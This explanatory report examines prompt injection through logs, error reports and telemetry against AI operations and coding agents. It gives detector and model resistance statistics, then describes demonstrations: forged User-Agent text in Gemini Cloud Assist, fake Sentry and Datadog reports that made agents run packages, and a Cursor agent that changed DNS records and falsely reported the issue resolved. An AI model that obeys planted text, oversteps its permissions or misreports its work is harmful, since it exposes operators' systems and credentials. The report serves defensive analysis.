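An injection classifier is a separate model that estimates whether a piece of text is an attack. Pasquini and colleagues repeated the AIOpsDoom attacks on their agents with three of these classifiers added. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a commercial service whose workings are mostly secret. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small open model trained to detect injections and jailbreaks. DataSentinel is a language model that academic researchers fine-tuned against simulated attackers that try to evade it. Each classifier checked each line of telemetry and command output separately.

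Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted remedy, and DataSentinel missed 85%. None of the three flagged a harmless line, so the paper gives them all perfect precision (the share of alarms that correspond to a real problem). That score means little for Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2, because they raised no alarms at all. It is more impressive for DataSentinel, which did catch some of the attacks.

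Shah found similar results for texts that contain explicit commands. Prompt Shields caught one of the 32, the most blatant override. Google's Model Armor caught none. ProtectAI's open classifier caught one but also flagged a harmless control. Amazon's guardrail did not inspect tool call results, so it never examined the logs. When Shah reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its safety guardrails.

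The detectors did flag the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log format, though the paper gives no rates for this comparison. Shah's explanation is that developers train these classifiers mainly on blunt attacks addressed to a chatbot. Timestamps, severity levels, service names and stack traces make the whole passage look like routine machine output, even when it contains a short planted sentence.

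The operational wording is harder to deal with, because better training examples may not help. "Restore the service by granting this permission" is good advice in a runbook and an attack in a username. The difference is who wrote it, which a classifier cannot tell from the words alone. A stricter classifier will also flag genuine repair notes and old incident reports, which are among the most useful things for an agent to read. Similarly, Mikhalev argues in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (2026) that a sufficiently strict filter on test results would remove the error details that the agent is there to read.

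Detectors are more useful against text that reads like an instruction to an AI. Anthropic runs detectors called probes on the results of tool calls in many of its products. It published their effect in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on its tests of the model. In coding tasks, the probes cut the share of successful attacks from 0.56% to 0.18% on Opus 5 and from 7.03% to 2.09% on the older Opus 4.8. On Claude Mythos 5, the rate barely changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%. A filter that stops two thirds of attacks is worth having, but these attacks were hidden instructions rather than false diagnoses.

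### What an 8.8% success rate means over ten attempts

Claude Opus 4.6 ran the planted command in 8.8% of *LogJack*'s trials. If every attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)^10 ≈ 0.60.

So a model that resists more than nine times out of ten would give way to a persistent attacker about 60% of the time.

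But the attempts are not independent. The 8.8% is an average over 32 different texts, and a model tends to respond to the same text in the same way each time. GPT-4o, for example, obeyed one text in all five trials and resisted another in all five. Suppose that Opus always obeyed three of the 32 texts and no others. That would give 15 successes in 160 trials, one more than the 14 that Shah recorded. An attacker who picked one text at random and sent it ten times would then have about a 9% chance of success, because the nine repeats would add nothing. An attacker who sent ten different texts would have about a 69% chance. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but sending different texts should still work much better than repeating one.

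Published results for other models show this clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them. If attempts were independent, the success rate would rise to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred.

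In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. With extended reasoning on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. The average of 0.54% is therefore not a useful guide for an operator whose system resembles the weak scenario.

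Clustering also makes *LogJack*'s figures less certain. Shah calculated the 95% confidence intervals as if each model had faced 160 separate tests, but each faced 32 texts, five times each. If the five trials of a text always agree, they contain no more information than one. In that case, the upper limit on the attack success rate for Sonnet, against which no attack succeeded, rises from 2.3% to about 11%, and the interval for Opus widens from 4.9–14.2% to roughly 2–25%. These wider intervals are the worst case, and the correct ones lie between them and the published ones. The gap between Llama and Sonnet is far too large for this to matter, but the paper does not firmly establish that Sonnet resists better than Opus.

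The AIOpsDoom fuzzer leaves dozens of nearly identical copies of a planted remedy in the logs, so a detector that misses one will probably miss most of the others. If a detector instead caught 15% of lines at random, it would almost certainly flag at least one copy, and a single flag could be enough to alert a person.

### Models trained to resist injection

Developers now train models to resist injection. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described one approach, the instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to prioritise instructions from its developer and user over any that arrive in other text. This kind of training seems to have worked against familiar attacks. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator based on earlier research on prompt injection, and it predicted that direct overrides would make the model mislabel 92% of attacks. The real gpt-4o-mini mislabelled none, probably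 because the usual override phrases are an obvious target for safety training.

Newer models also resist much stronger attacks. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on more than one model. The attacker tries to make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The figures below give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

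| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic published these figures about its own products. It tested its competitors through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Any such safeguards would tend to favour the competitors.

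OpenAI's own results show that indirect attacks, which include telemetry injection, succeed more often than direct ones, in which the user tries to override the rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. In October OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct and 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If the two sets of tests are comparable, direct attacks now almost never succeed, while indirect ones still succeed nearly 3% of the time.

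A model's resistance in one setting is also a poor guide to its resistance in another. Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in *LogJack*, but 50.7% of attack attempts against it succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when it worked through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th, VentureBeat also reported. Against Mythos 5, from the same generation as Opus 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in coding and 29.7% in the browser. A good score on coding or browsing may therefore not carry over to reading logs.

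### Attacks adapted to the defence

*LogJack*, the AIOpsDoom study and the experiments by Pandey and Bhujang all used texts written in advance. A determined attacker would find out what the defence catches and change the text until it gets through. Zhan and colleagues used adaptive attacks of this kind in 2025 and bypassed all eight defences they tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks defeat defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic cites that paper as a reason not to rely on fixed collections of known attacks, which can make a model look safer than it is.

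Two of the three detectors tested against AIOpsDoom missed every planted remedy, even though Pasquini and colleagues had not adapted the remedies to any detector. An attacker who needed to adapt could do much of the work in private, since anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test wordings on it before sending any requests to the target.

Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. In the coding tests, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 23 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 13 against Opus 5, both with extended reasoning. The probes reduced the Opus 5 figure to four. But Shade had developed its attacks against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then reused them on the new ones, so the coding results do not show what an attacker could achieve by developing attacks against Opus 5 itself.

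In other respects the tests were harder than real life. Shade could refine its attacks on the same scenarios that Anthropic then used for scoring. An outsider attacking an operations agent usually cannot see the agent's prompt, tools or answer, and may learn only whether the harmful change eventually appeared on the target. This limited feedback slows adaptation, though an attacker could still practise on a private copy of a similar agent.

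### Will better models solve the problem?

The optimistic case is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. In Anthropic's browser tests without added safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8, 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

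By contrast, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks in business workflows, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in showing that attacks succeed, just as Anthropic has an interest in reporting low attack success rates.

Many agents will run on other models even if the best ones become almost immune. In November 2026, Mikhalev tested three open models on summarising failed website tests. One failure message quoted a customer's delivery note, which contained instructions to the AI, including a request to leave the failure out of the summary. One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 trials, the others in 12 and nine. Those two still copied the note into nearly every summary, which passes the planted text to the next person or system that reads it. All the trials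 used the same note, so the rates are weak evidence about other wordings, but they show that a current deployment can still be about as easy to fool as Llama was in *LogJack*.

The zero in the browser tests also depended on checking actions as well as text, because the safeguards combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Many operations agents only recommend a fix, so when they make a harmful recommendation, there may be no tool call for the classifier to block.

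A more basic doubt is whether training against prompt injection teaches a model to reject false explanations. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction in the results of a tool call, and counts an attack as successful when the model follows that instruction as though the user had given it. A model can learn to refuse every such instruction and still believe the false explanation in a planted remedy. The agent cannot disregard the logs, because its job is to read them as evidence. To reject the false diagnosis on SocialNet, it would have to notice that a username is a strange place for repair advice, or work out that the explanation is technically wrong.

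Recognising planted text depends on diagnostic skill and on knowing where each piece of text came from. Better models will probably improve at both. Anthropic's published tests cover coding, tool use, computer use and browsing, and a low attack success rate in them does not show how often the same model would believe a well-written lie in an error log.

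## Which real products have been shown to be exposed?

Security companies have demonstrated telemetry injection against Google's cloud assistant and against coding agents connected to Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog. In most of these demonstrations, the agent carried out the harmful action, whereas AIOpsDoom scored only the actions agents proposed. The demonstrations are better evidence that an attack can work than of how often it does, because the companies sell security products and the published accounts rarely give the number of trials used to calculate a success rate.

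### A phishing link in a log summary

Gemini Cloud Assist, an AI assistant for Google's cloud customers, can explain log entries. In December 2024, the security company Tenable told Google that outsiders could influence those explanations. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could do this through input that the system logs, such as the User-Agent header.

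Tenable's *The Trifecta*, a fuller account from September 2025, describes the test. The researchers set up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that runs when it receives a web request. They sent it a request with planted text in the User-Agent header, and Google's logging service recorded the text. Acting as the victim, they then opened the log viewer and asked Gemini about the entry. Gemini's summary contained the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page.

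The planted text began with characters that imitated the end of the User-Agent field, so that Gemini would read the rest as an instruction rather than as part of the entry. Pandey and Bhujang later found that this kind of forged structure was the most effective attack on summaries.

The victim did not have to click on the poisoned entry, because an ordinary question, such as why an app was failing for some users, could lead Gemini to fetch it. The viewer hid the planted text unless the user expanded the details. The attacker needed no account, and Tenable lists ten kinds of Google Cloud service that would record the attacker's request.

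Gemini could also query the customer's inventory of cloud resources. Tenable describes a more serious attack that uses this access. Planted text would tell Gemini to look up publicly reachable resources or badly configured permissions and put the results in a link, which would leak them when the user clicked it. Tenable thought this attack should be possible but demonstrated only the phishing link, and it gave no success rate.

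Google confirmed the finding in January 2025, paid Tenable a bounty, and reported a fix on 5 March, 76 days after the original report. Gemini now shows the full address of links in log summaries instead of turning them into clickable text. This makes phishing harder because users can see where a link leads. But the change affects only how the answer looks, so it would not stop planted text from making a summary wrong, for example by describing an attack as harmless.

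### False error reports sent to Sentry

Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps, and developers can connect their coding agents to it through MCP. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), dated 9 June, described an attack on these agents, which the company named Agentjacking. Tenet sells protection against rogue AI agents and launched eight days later, on 17 June, according to Riley's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026).

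The attacker copies the target's public ingestion key from its website and uses it to send Sentry a false error report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, Tenet put formatted text in the error message and in the names of other fields. When Sentry's MCP server passed the report to an agent, the text looked exactly like Sentry's own template and included a command in a section labeled as the resolution.

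A developer then asked the agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetched the report and ran the command, which downloaded and executed a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Sentry's server only supplies data, so the attack also required the agent to have command-line access with the developer's permissions. Tenet's package was a harmless test, but a malicious one could have taken cloud keys, passwords for code repositories and anything else the developer could access.

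Tenet reports that in controlled testing, more than 100 agents acted on its false errors, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) adds that the technique worked on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines.

The overall success rate was 85% across three popular coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Infosecurity Magazine refers to more than 100 "real-world targets", while Pinggy (2026), a developer tools company, describes them as consenting organisations. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the exact number of trials or a separate rate for each agent. If there were 100 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would be about 76% to 91%.

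According to Pinggy, most of the failures came from agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. The 85% therefore partly reflects how people had configured their agents. A team that required approval for every command would presumably have seen a lower rate with the same model.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that agents ran the attacker's command even when their prompts warned them to ignore untrusted data. Pandey and Bhujang had found that such warnings helped gpt-4o-mini in some tasks and made little difference in others.

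Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's demonstration, but an attacker can avoid it by using different words.

### A blocked request that changed DNS records

Tenet presented further attacks, under the name Ghostjacking, at DEF CON on 9 August 2026. One began with a request that a firewall had correctly blocked.

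Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of all web traffic, offers a firewall that inspects requests before they reach a customer's site. When it blocks a request, it logs the sender's text word for word. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how Tenet sent a request that the firewall would reject, with planted text in the User-Agent header. The text imitated a security scanner's report of a problem with the site's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain.

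In the demonstration, a Cursor agent had one MCP connection for reading Cloudflare's data and another for changing settings. It tried to fix the problem described in the false finding by altering one record and adding another, which meant web and email traffic could go to the attacker's domain. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent then reported the issue as resolved. An analyst who read only the agent's report would have had no reason to check the records.

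Tenet says the attack also worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. If this means nine successes in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 55% to almost 100%.

Even the lower figure is surprising, because the same model never ran a planted command in *LogJack*'s 160 trials. The agents and tasks were different, and changing a DNS record may look less suspicious than the commands Shah planted. Shah also wrote his texts in advance, while Tenet could revise its text until it worked. SecurityWeek describes a related experiment in which Tenet had one AI session develop an attack on another. Each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, and eventually the target carried out the attack. If Tenet refined the Cloudflare text in a similar way, this could explain much of the difference.

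The Datadog attack was closer to Agentjacking. Datadog, a monitoring service, also issues public ingestion keys, and Tenet used one to plant a false "urgent diagnostic" alert with a suggested fix. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the command in the alert, and Tenet's package sent out cloud credentials and other secrets. Neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek gives a success rate for this attack.

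Tenet told Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry about its findings in June. It told SC Media that the problems had been fixed before the talk "where fixable", and that the platforms accept that they cannot fix the underlying weakness on their side. SC Media's article contains no statement from Cloudflare or Datadog.

### One agent repeats the planted fix to another

Tenet's third Ghostjacking attack used two agents, Cursor and Seer, Sentry's own AI agent for analysing errors. When Cursor queried Sentry about an error through MCP, Seer read the false report first and returned an analysis. According to SC Media, the analysis presented the attacker's fix as Seer's own finding. Cursor followed it and ran the malicious package.

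Cursor read the fix in a diagnosis from Sentry's own analysis agent, although it came from an error message that any stranger could have written. A cautious agent might doubt repair advice in a tainted field, but it has much less reason to doubt a diagnosis from the monitoring service. A label marking the original field as untrusted would not have helped unless it survived the hand-over between the agents.

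Cursor had no evidence beyond Seer's output, and Seer had taken the fix from the attacker, but a developer could also mistake this for two agents independently agreeing on a diagnosis. In Mikhalev's tests, models that did not obey a planted note still copied it into nearly every summary. The Seer demonstration suggests how dangerous this copying could be when another agent reads the summary and can run commands. The published accounts report that the attack worked, but not how often Seer adopted the planted fix or how often Cursor acted on it.

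### How many organisations are exposed?

Tenet also searched the internet for organisations that might be vulnerable. It counted keys and configurations, which are much easier to find than agents that would obey an attacker.

| What Tenet found | What an outsider could do | What an attack would still require |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations with usable Sentry keys | Submit false error reports | An agent that reads Sentry and can run commands |
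| More than 2,700 Datadog keys | Submit false log entries | An agent that reads Datadog and can run commands |
| At least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up | Put text in the firewall's log | Someone who asks the agent to review blocked requests, and permission for the agent to change settings |

The Datadog figure counts keys, so the number of organisations could be lower. Of the 2,388 organisations with Sentry keys, 71 run websites among the million most visited, according to Pinggy. All of them could receive false error reports, which is a nuisance in itself, but we cannot tell from the count how many use a coding agent to read the reports.

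Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This seems to be based on market share, since the article notes that 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. Being a customer does not make a company vulnerable to this attack. Tenet confirmed that six Fortune 500 companies, just over 1%, had the Cloudflare set-up.

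The strongest evidence of real exposure is that more than 100 agents ran Tenet's Sentry test. If Pinggy is right that they belonged to outside organisations, ordinary working configurations were vulnerable, not just ones that Tenet had built. The Ghostjacking results are weaker evidence of real exposure. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026), an entry in the security company's list of AI incidents, describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests.

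Tenet's claim that no existing security control catches these attacks is also too strong. Firewalls and endpoint monitoring may well see nothing wrong when an agent uses permissions it already has. But Tenet itself recommends blocking outbound network access by default, and says this alone stops both the download and the data leak. (The same measure would probably not have prevented the DNS change, because the agent made it through an approved connection to Cloudflare.)

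### Have criminals used telemetry this way?

No confirmed case of criminals hijacking an agent through telemetry seems to be public as of early December 2026. PointGuard AI's *Agentjacking Shows Coding Agents Can Take the Bait* (2026) classifies the Sentry attack as a demonstrated attack pattern.

The closest known attack used GitHub issues, the public bug reports of software projects. In February 2026, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw attacked open-source projects on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* (2026) describes how the agent planted a prompt injection in issues, aimed at projects that used Claude Code in an automated workflow. GitHub issues are not telemetry, but they resemble Sentry's error reports in that outsiders can write both and coding agents read both to find out what needs fixing.

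Attackers also plant instructions on web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched the public web for known injection patterns, using a collection of two to three billion pages crawled each month. The article reports that both Google and the security company Forcepoint found real examples. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also documents real web-based attacks. People who already write such text would need little extra skill to put it in a request header.

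The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. A hijacked agent uses its normal tools and its owner's permissions, so its actions can look like routine work. Unless the operator keeps a record of what the agent read, an investigator may never connect a changed setting to the log line that caused it. But a large campaign would be hard to hide completely, because it would leave false reports in many companies' Sentry accounts and a malicious package in a public registry.

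### Who should fix it?

Google ran the logging service, the assistant and the model, so it alone was responsible for what Tenable found. The Next Web concluded that "nobody wants to own the fix" in the Sentry case, where one company stores the error reports, another makes the agent, and the customer decides what the agent may do.

Sentry argues that it cannot recognise a false report when it arrives. Pinggy explains that genuine error messages often contain code, so a command in a message doesn't prove that the report is false. Sentry also cannot keep the key secret, because browsers need it. *Agentjacking* (Vaughan, 2026) says that Sentry therefore left the root cause to model vendors and agent developers, and calls this position "architecturally honest". Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, adds that Sentry pointed to protective software that model vendors already run. Cloudflare could make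 a similar argument about its firewall log, since analysts need to see what an attacker sent.

This is a good argument about what Sentry accepts, but a weaker one about what it sends to agents. Sentry may not know whether a report is true, but it knows which parts of its MCP response came from the report and which it wrote itself. Tenet's attack worked by making the two look the same. Sentry could label each part, though a model might ignore the labels. Sentry also built an agent, Seer, so it is one of the developers it has left to handle the problem.

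Model makers can answer that training may never make a model completely safe, as OpenAI has admitted, and that anyone who lets a model read outsiders' text should therefore limit what it can do afterwards. They do fix specific software faults. Tenet also found that a poisoned document could get data out of Claude Desktop's protected environment, because a network gateway accepted an access token supplied by the attacker. Anthropic fixed this before the DEF CON talk. That fault had a well-defined fix, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will disbelieve a false log entry.

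But companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI make coding agents as well as models, and they choose the agents' default permissions and when an agent must ask before running a command. If confirmation prompts account for most of the failed Agentjacking attacks, those defaults matter a great deal. Some developers sensibly told their agents to ignore untrusted data, but this did not protect them.

Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security research firm IANS, places the responsibility on operators. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), he advises them to treat monitoring systems with public keys as "open to anyone" and to limit what an agent may do with what it reads there. He also lists fraud alerts, support tickets and mailboxes for reporting phishing as risky inputs. The practical case for this view is strong because only the operator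 knows which tools an agent can reach, and the operator can remove a permission now rather than wait for a better model.

Operators can say that they followed the vendors' advice. Sentry documents its key as safe to publish, and Tenet says its Cloudflare attack worked on the set-up Cloudflare recommends. Each connection may look reasonable when a developer approves it. The danger arises only when the same agent can read strangers' text through one connection and change a live system through another. Tenet proposes software that checks what an agent is about to do and can stop it. The company sells such protection, but it has also released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that restricts what Cursor and Claude Code can do.

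## How reliable are alerts when nobody is attacking?

An operations agent usually starts working when it receives an alert. On a large system, most alerts can be false even if the detector is wrong only once in a thousand checks. An agent that trusts a false alert looks for a fault that does not exist. Even when the fault is real, telemetry that nobody has tampered with can point to the wrong service, and in recent tests, agents often blamed that service.

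### How a monitoring system decides to send an alert

The simplest detector is a fixed threshold, such as the half-second limit on response time in the Prometheus rule described earlier. Engineers can easily understand and check such a rule, but they have to choose the limit. Half a second may be slow for a login page but normal for a monthly report.

A statistical baseline replaces a fixed alert threshold with one computed from recent data. A common version takes the mean and standard deviation of a metric over a moving window and flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the metric followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of ordinary values would be flagged. The baseline adjusts as traffic grows, but it also adjusts to a fault that develops slowly, and an attacker can shift it on purpose.

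Learned detectors are models, often neural networks, trained on a metric's history. Many predict the next value and use the size of the error as an anomaly score. Someone still has to choose the score above which the system sends an alert.

Log anomaly detectors usually reduce each line to a template, or log key, that omits variable parts such as file names. *ClusterLog* (2023) describes a typical design, in which a model reads ten consecutive keys and estimates the probability of each possible next key. If the actual next key is not among the most likely ones, the detector counts an anomaly. This can reveal a fault that produces no error message but changes the order of ordinary messages. However, a new message introduced by a software release will also look anomalous until someone retrains the model.

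### Why a low false-positive rate is not enough

Three measures describe how good a detector is:

- Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to a real problem.
- Recall is the share of real problems that set off an alarm.
- The false-positive rate is the share of checks that raise an alarm when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 metrics and checks each of them every minute, which makes 1.44 million checks a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises about 1,440 false alarms. If there are 20 real incidents that day and the detector catches them all, its precision is

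20 / (20 + 1,440) ≈ 1.4%.

Only one alarm in 73 is real, even with perfect recall and a low false-positive rate, because real incidents are rare among all the checks (the base rate is low). For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be 72 times lower, at about 0.0014%.

These numbers are illustrative, and the company's engineers would probably receive far fewer than 1,440 messages. A metric that stays out of range for ten minutes fails ten checks but normally produces one alert. Teams also add a delay before a rule fires, which prevents alerts about short spikes but delays warnings of real incidents.

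An alert can also be correct but unactionable, meaning that nobody needs to do anything about it. The nightly backup mentioned earlier sets off such an alert, because the database really is slow. This alert may be harder for an agent to dismiss than a faulty measurement, because the metrics, logs and traces will all show that the database is slow. The agent has to know about the backup to recognize that no action is needed.

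### Test data that is too easy or wrongly labelled

Published scores for anomaly detectors often look much better than the base-rate example suggests, partly because of the test data. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA, Numenta and a university laboratory. They found that most of the individual examples had at least one of four flaws: anomalies that were trivial to detect, unrealistically many anomalies, wrong labels, or anomalies near the end, where a machine failed.

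Wu and Keogh tested whether the anomalies were trivial to find by looking for them with a single line of basic code. For the Yahoo collection, the line flagged a point if the jump from the previous value was unusually large. It solved 316 of the 367 series (86.1%), which is competitive with most published results on the collection, including those of elaborate neural networks. The comparison somewhat favours the single line, because Wu and Keogh tuned its settings separately for each series, but 193 of the series needed only a fixed threshold.

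Some of the wrong labels are obvious. In one Yahoo series, the labels mark one part of a constant stretch as an anomaly and another part as normal. Another series has two nearly identical drops, but only one is labeled an anomaly, so a detector that flags both loses marks for the unlabeled one.

In some NASA series, a single region marked as anomalous makes up more than half of the test data. This removes the base-rate problem, because even a detector that flagged every point would have precision above 50%.

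### A scoring rule that rewards guessing

Scoring methods can be as misleading as the data. Many papers on metric detectors used point adjustment, a rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It counts every point in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. The reasoning, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), is that one alert during an incident may be enough for an engineer to respond in time.

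In the following ten-minute example, a real incident lasts from minute 4 to minute 8, and the detector flags minutes 2 and 6.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real incident | – | – | – | X | X | X | X | X | – | – |
| Detector's flags | – | X | – | – | – | X | – | – | – | – |
| After point adjustment | – | X | – | X | X | X | X | X | – | – |

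Before adjustment, one of the two flags is right, so precision is 50%. The detector found one of the five incident minutes, so recall is 20%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.29. After adjustment, five of six flags are right, so precision is 83%. All five incident minutes count as found, so recall is 100%. F1 rises to 0.91, although the detector itself flagged no additional minutes.

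Counting the incident as found is reasonable, but the rule counts it five times, while the false alarm at minute 2 counts only once. The distortion grows with the length of the incident. A detector that flags 5% of minutes at random has a 99% chance of flagging at least one minute of a 100-minute incident (1 − 0.95^100), and it then gets credit for all 100 minutes.

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim and colleagues (2021) evaluated random anomaly scores on standard datasets. These reached F1 values between 0.80 and 0.97 with point adjustment, and between 0.08 and 0.23 without it. A detector with no skill could therefore match the best published methods when point adjustment is used.

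### Log tests that leak the answers

Researchers often test log anomaly detectors on HDFS, a collection of logs from a distributed file system, and BGL, a collection from a supercomputer. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) counted how often each type of message occurs in each of HDFS's 575,061 sessions. There are only 589 different sets of counts, and 99.96% of sessions have the same counts as at least one other session. In BGL, the same is true of 88.86% of 100-line windows. If a researcher splits such data into training and test sets at random, most test examples will have the same counts as a training example, so a detector can do well by memorizing the training set.

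A random split can also put later logs in the training set and earlier ones in the test set. A deployed detector is trained only on past logs, and it regularly receives messages that did not exist when it was trained. *Try with Simpler* (2023) warns that this kind of data leakage hides the problem of unseen log events.

How researchers group the lines also matters, because a group usually counts as anomalous if it contains even one anomalous line. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022), 81.7% of the test groups from Spirit, another set of supercomputer logs, were anomalous when each group held an hour of logs, but only 3.5% were when each held 100 lines. A detector that flagged every group would get an F1 score of 0.90 on the hourly groups and 0.07 on the 100-line groups. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) notes a related problem in datasets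 that label whole sequences, where the normal lines in an anomalous sequence get the same label as the bad ones.

### Do newer tests solve this?

Newer benchmarks correct some of these faults. Wu and Keogh released an archive designed to have exactly one anomaly in each test series, so a detector only has to locate it. In 2024, Liu and Paparrizos released TSB-AD, which corrects inconsistent labels and makes more realistic assumptions about where anomalies occur, according to *PaAno* (2026). *PaAno* introduces a new detector and evaluates it without point adjustment, using four measures that do not depend on choosing an alert threshold.

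In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether a random detector could also score well on the measures that have replaced point adjustment. With a single attempt, it reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score on no more than 11% of the series, whichever measure was used. When Lyu kept the best of several random attempts, three were enough for a competitive affiliation-F1 score on a quarter of the series. Measures based on the ROC curve took about nine to eleven attempts to reach the same point. Scores on measures based on precision and recall hardly changed, except on one dataset. Honest researchers who try ten versions of a detector and publish the best one get some of the same benefit.

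The detector in the base-rate example, with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would look almost ideal on a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. A precision-recall curve would show that 98.6% of its alarms are false. An operator choosing a detector for an agent should therefore ask for each detector's precision on data where incidents are as rare as they are in practice.

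### Ordinary causes of misleading telemetry

Even an accurate detector depends on what the system records, and ordinary operations can distort the records in several ways.

A new release can change normal response times, memory use or log messages, so a baseline learned from the old version raises alarms about the new one. This is called drift. A release can also cause a real fault many hours later. Edge Delta's *RCA Bench* tests whether models can find the code change behind an incident. One of its 36 incidents begins about 40 hours after the change that caused it, and every more recent release looks more suspicious. Edge Delta sells observability software and AI agents that use it.

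Blaming the latest change is still a sensible first guess. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration caused 39.5% of serious incidents. But dependency problems caused another 16.4% and infrastructure problems 15.8%. Those incidents may have nothing to do with a recent release.

Missing data can hide a real fault or suggest one that doesn't exist. Storing every trace is expensive, so many systems keep only a sample. If a system keeps 1% of traces at random and a fault affects 20 requests, there is an 82% chance that it kept no trace of any affected request (0.99^20). A service that crashes may also stop writing logs. A rule that counts error messages will then count fewer of them even though the service is down.

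Clock errors can make an effect appear to come before its cause. If a database fails one second before the service that depends on it, but the database server's clock is two seconds fast, the service's failure will appear first in the logs. An agent that looks for the earliest error will blame the service instead of the database.

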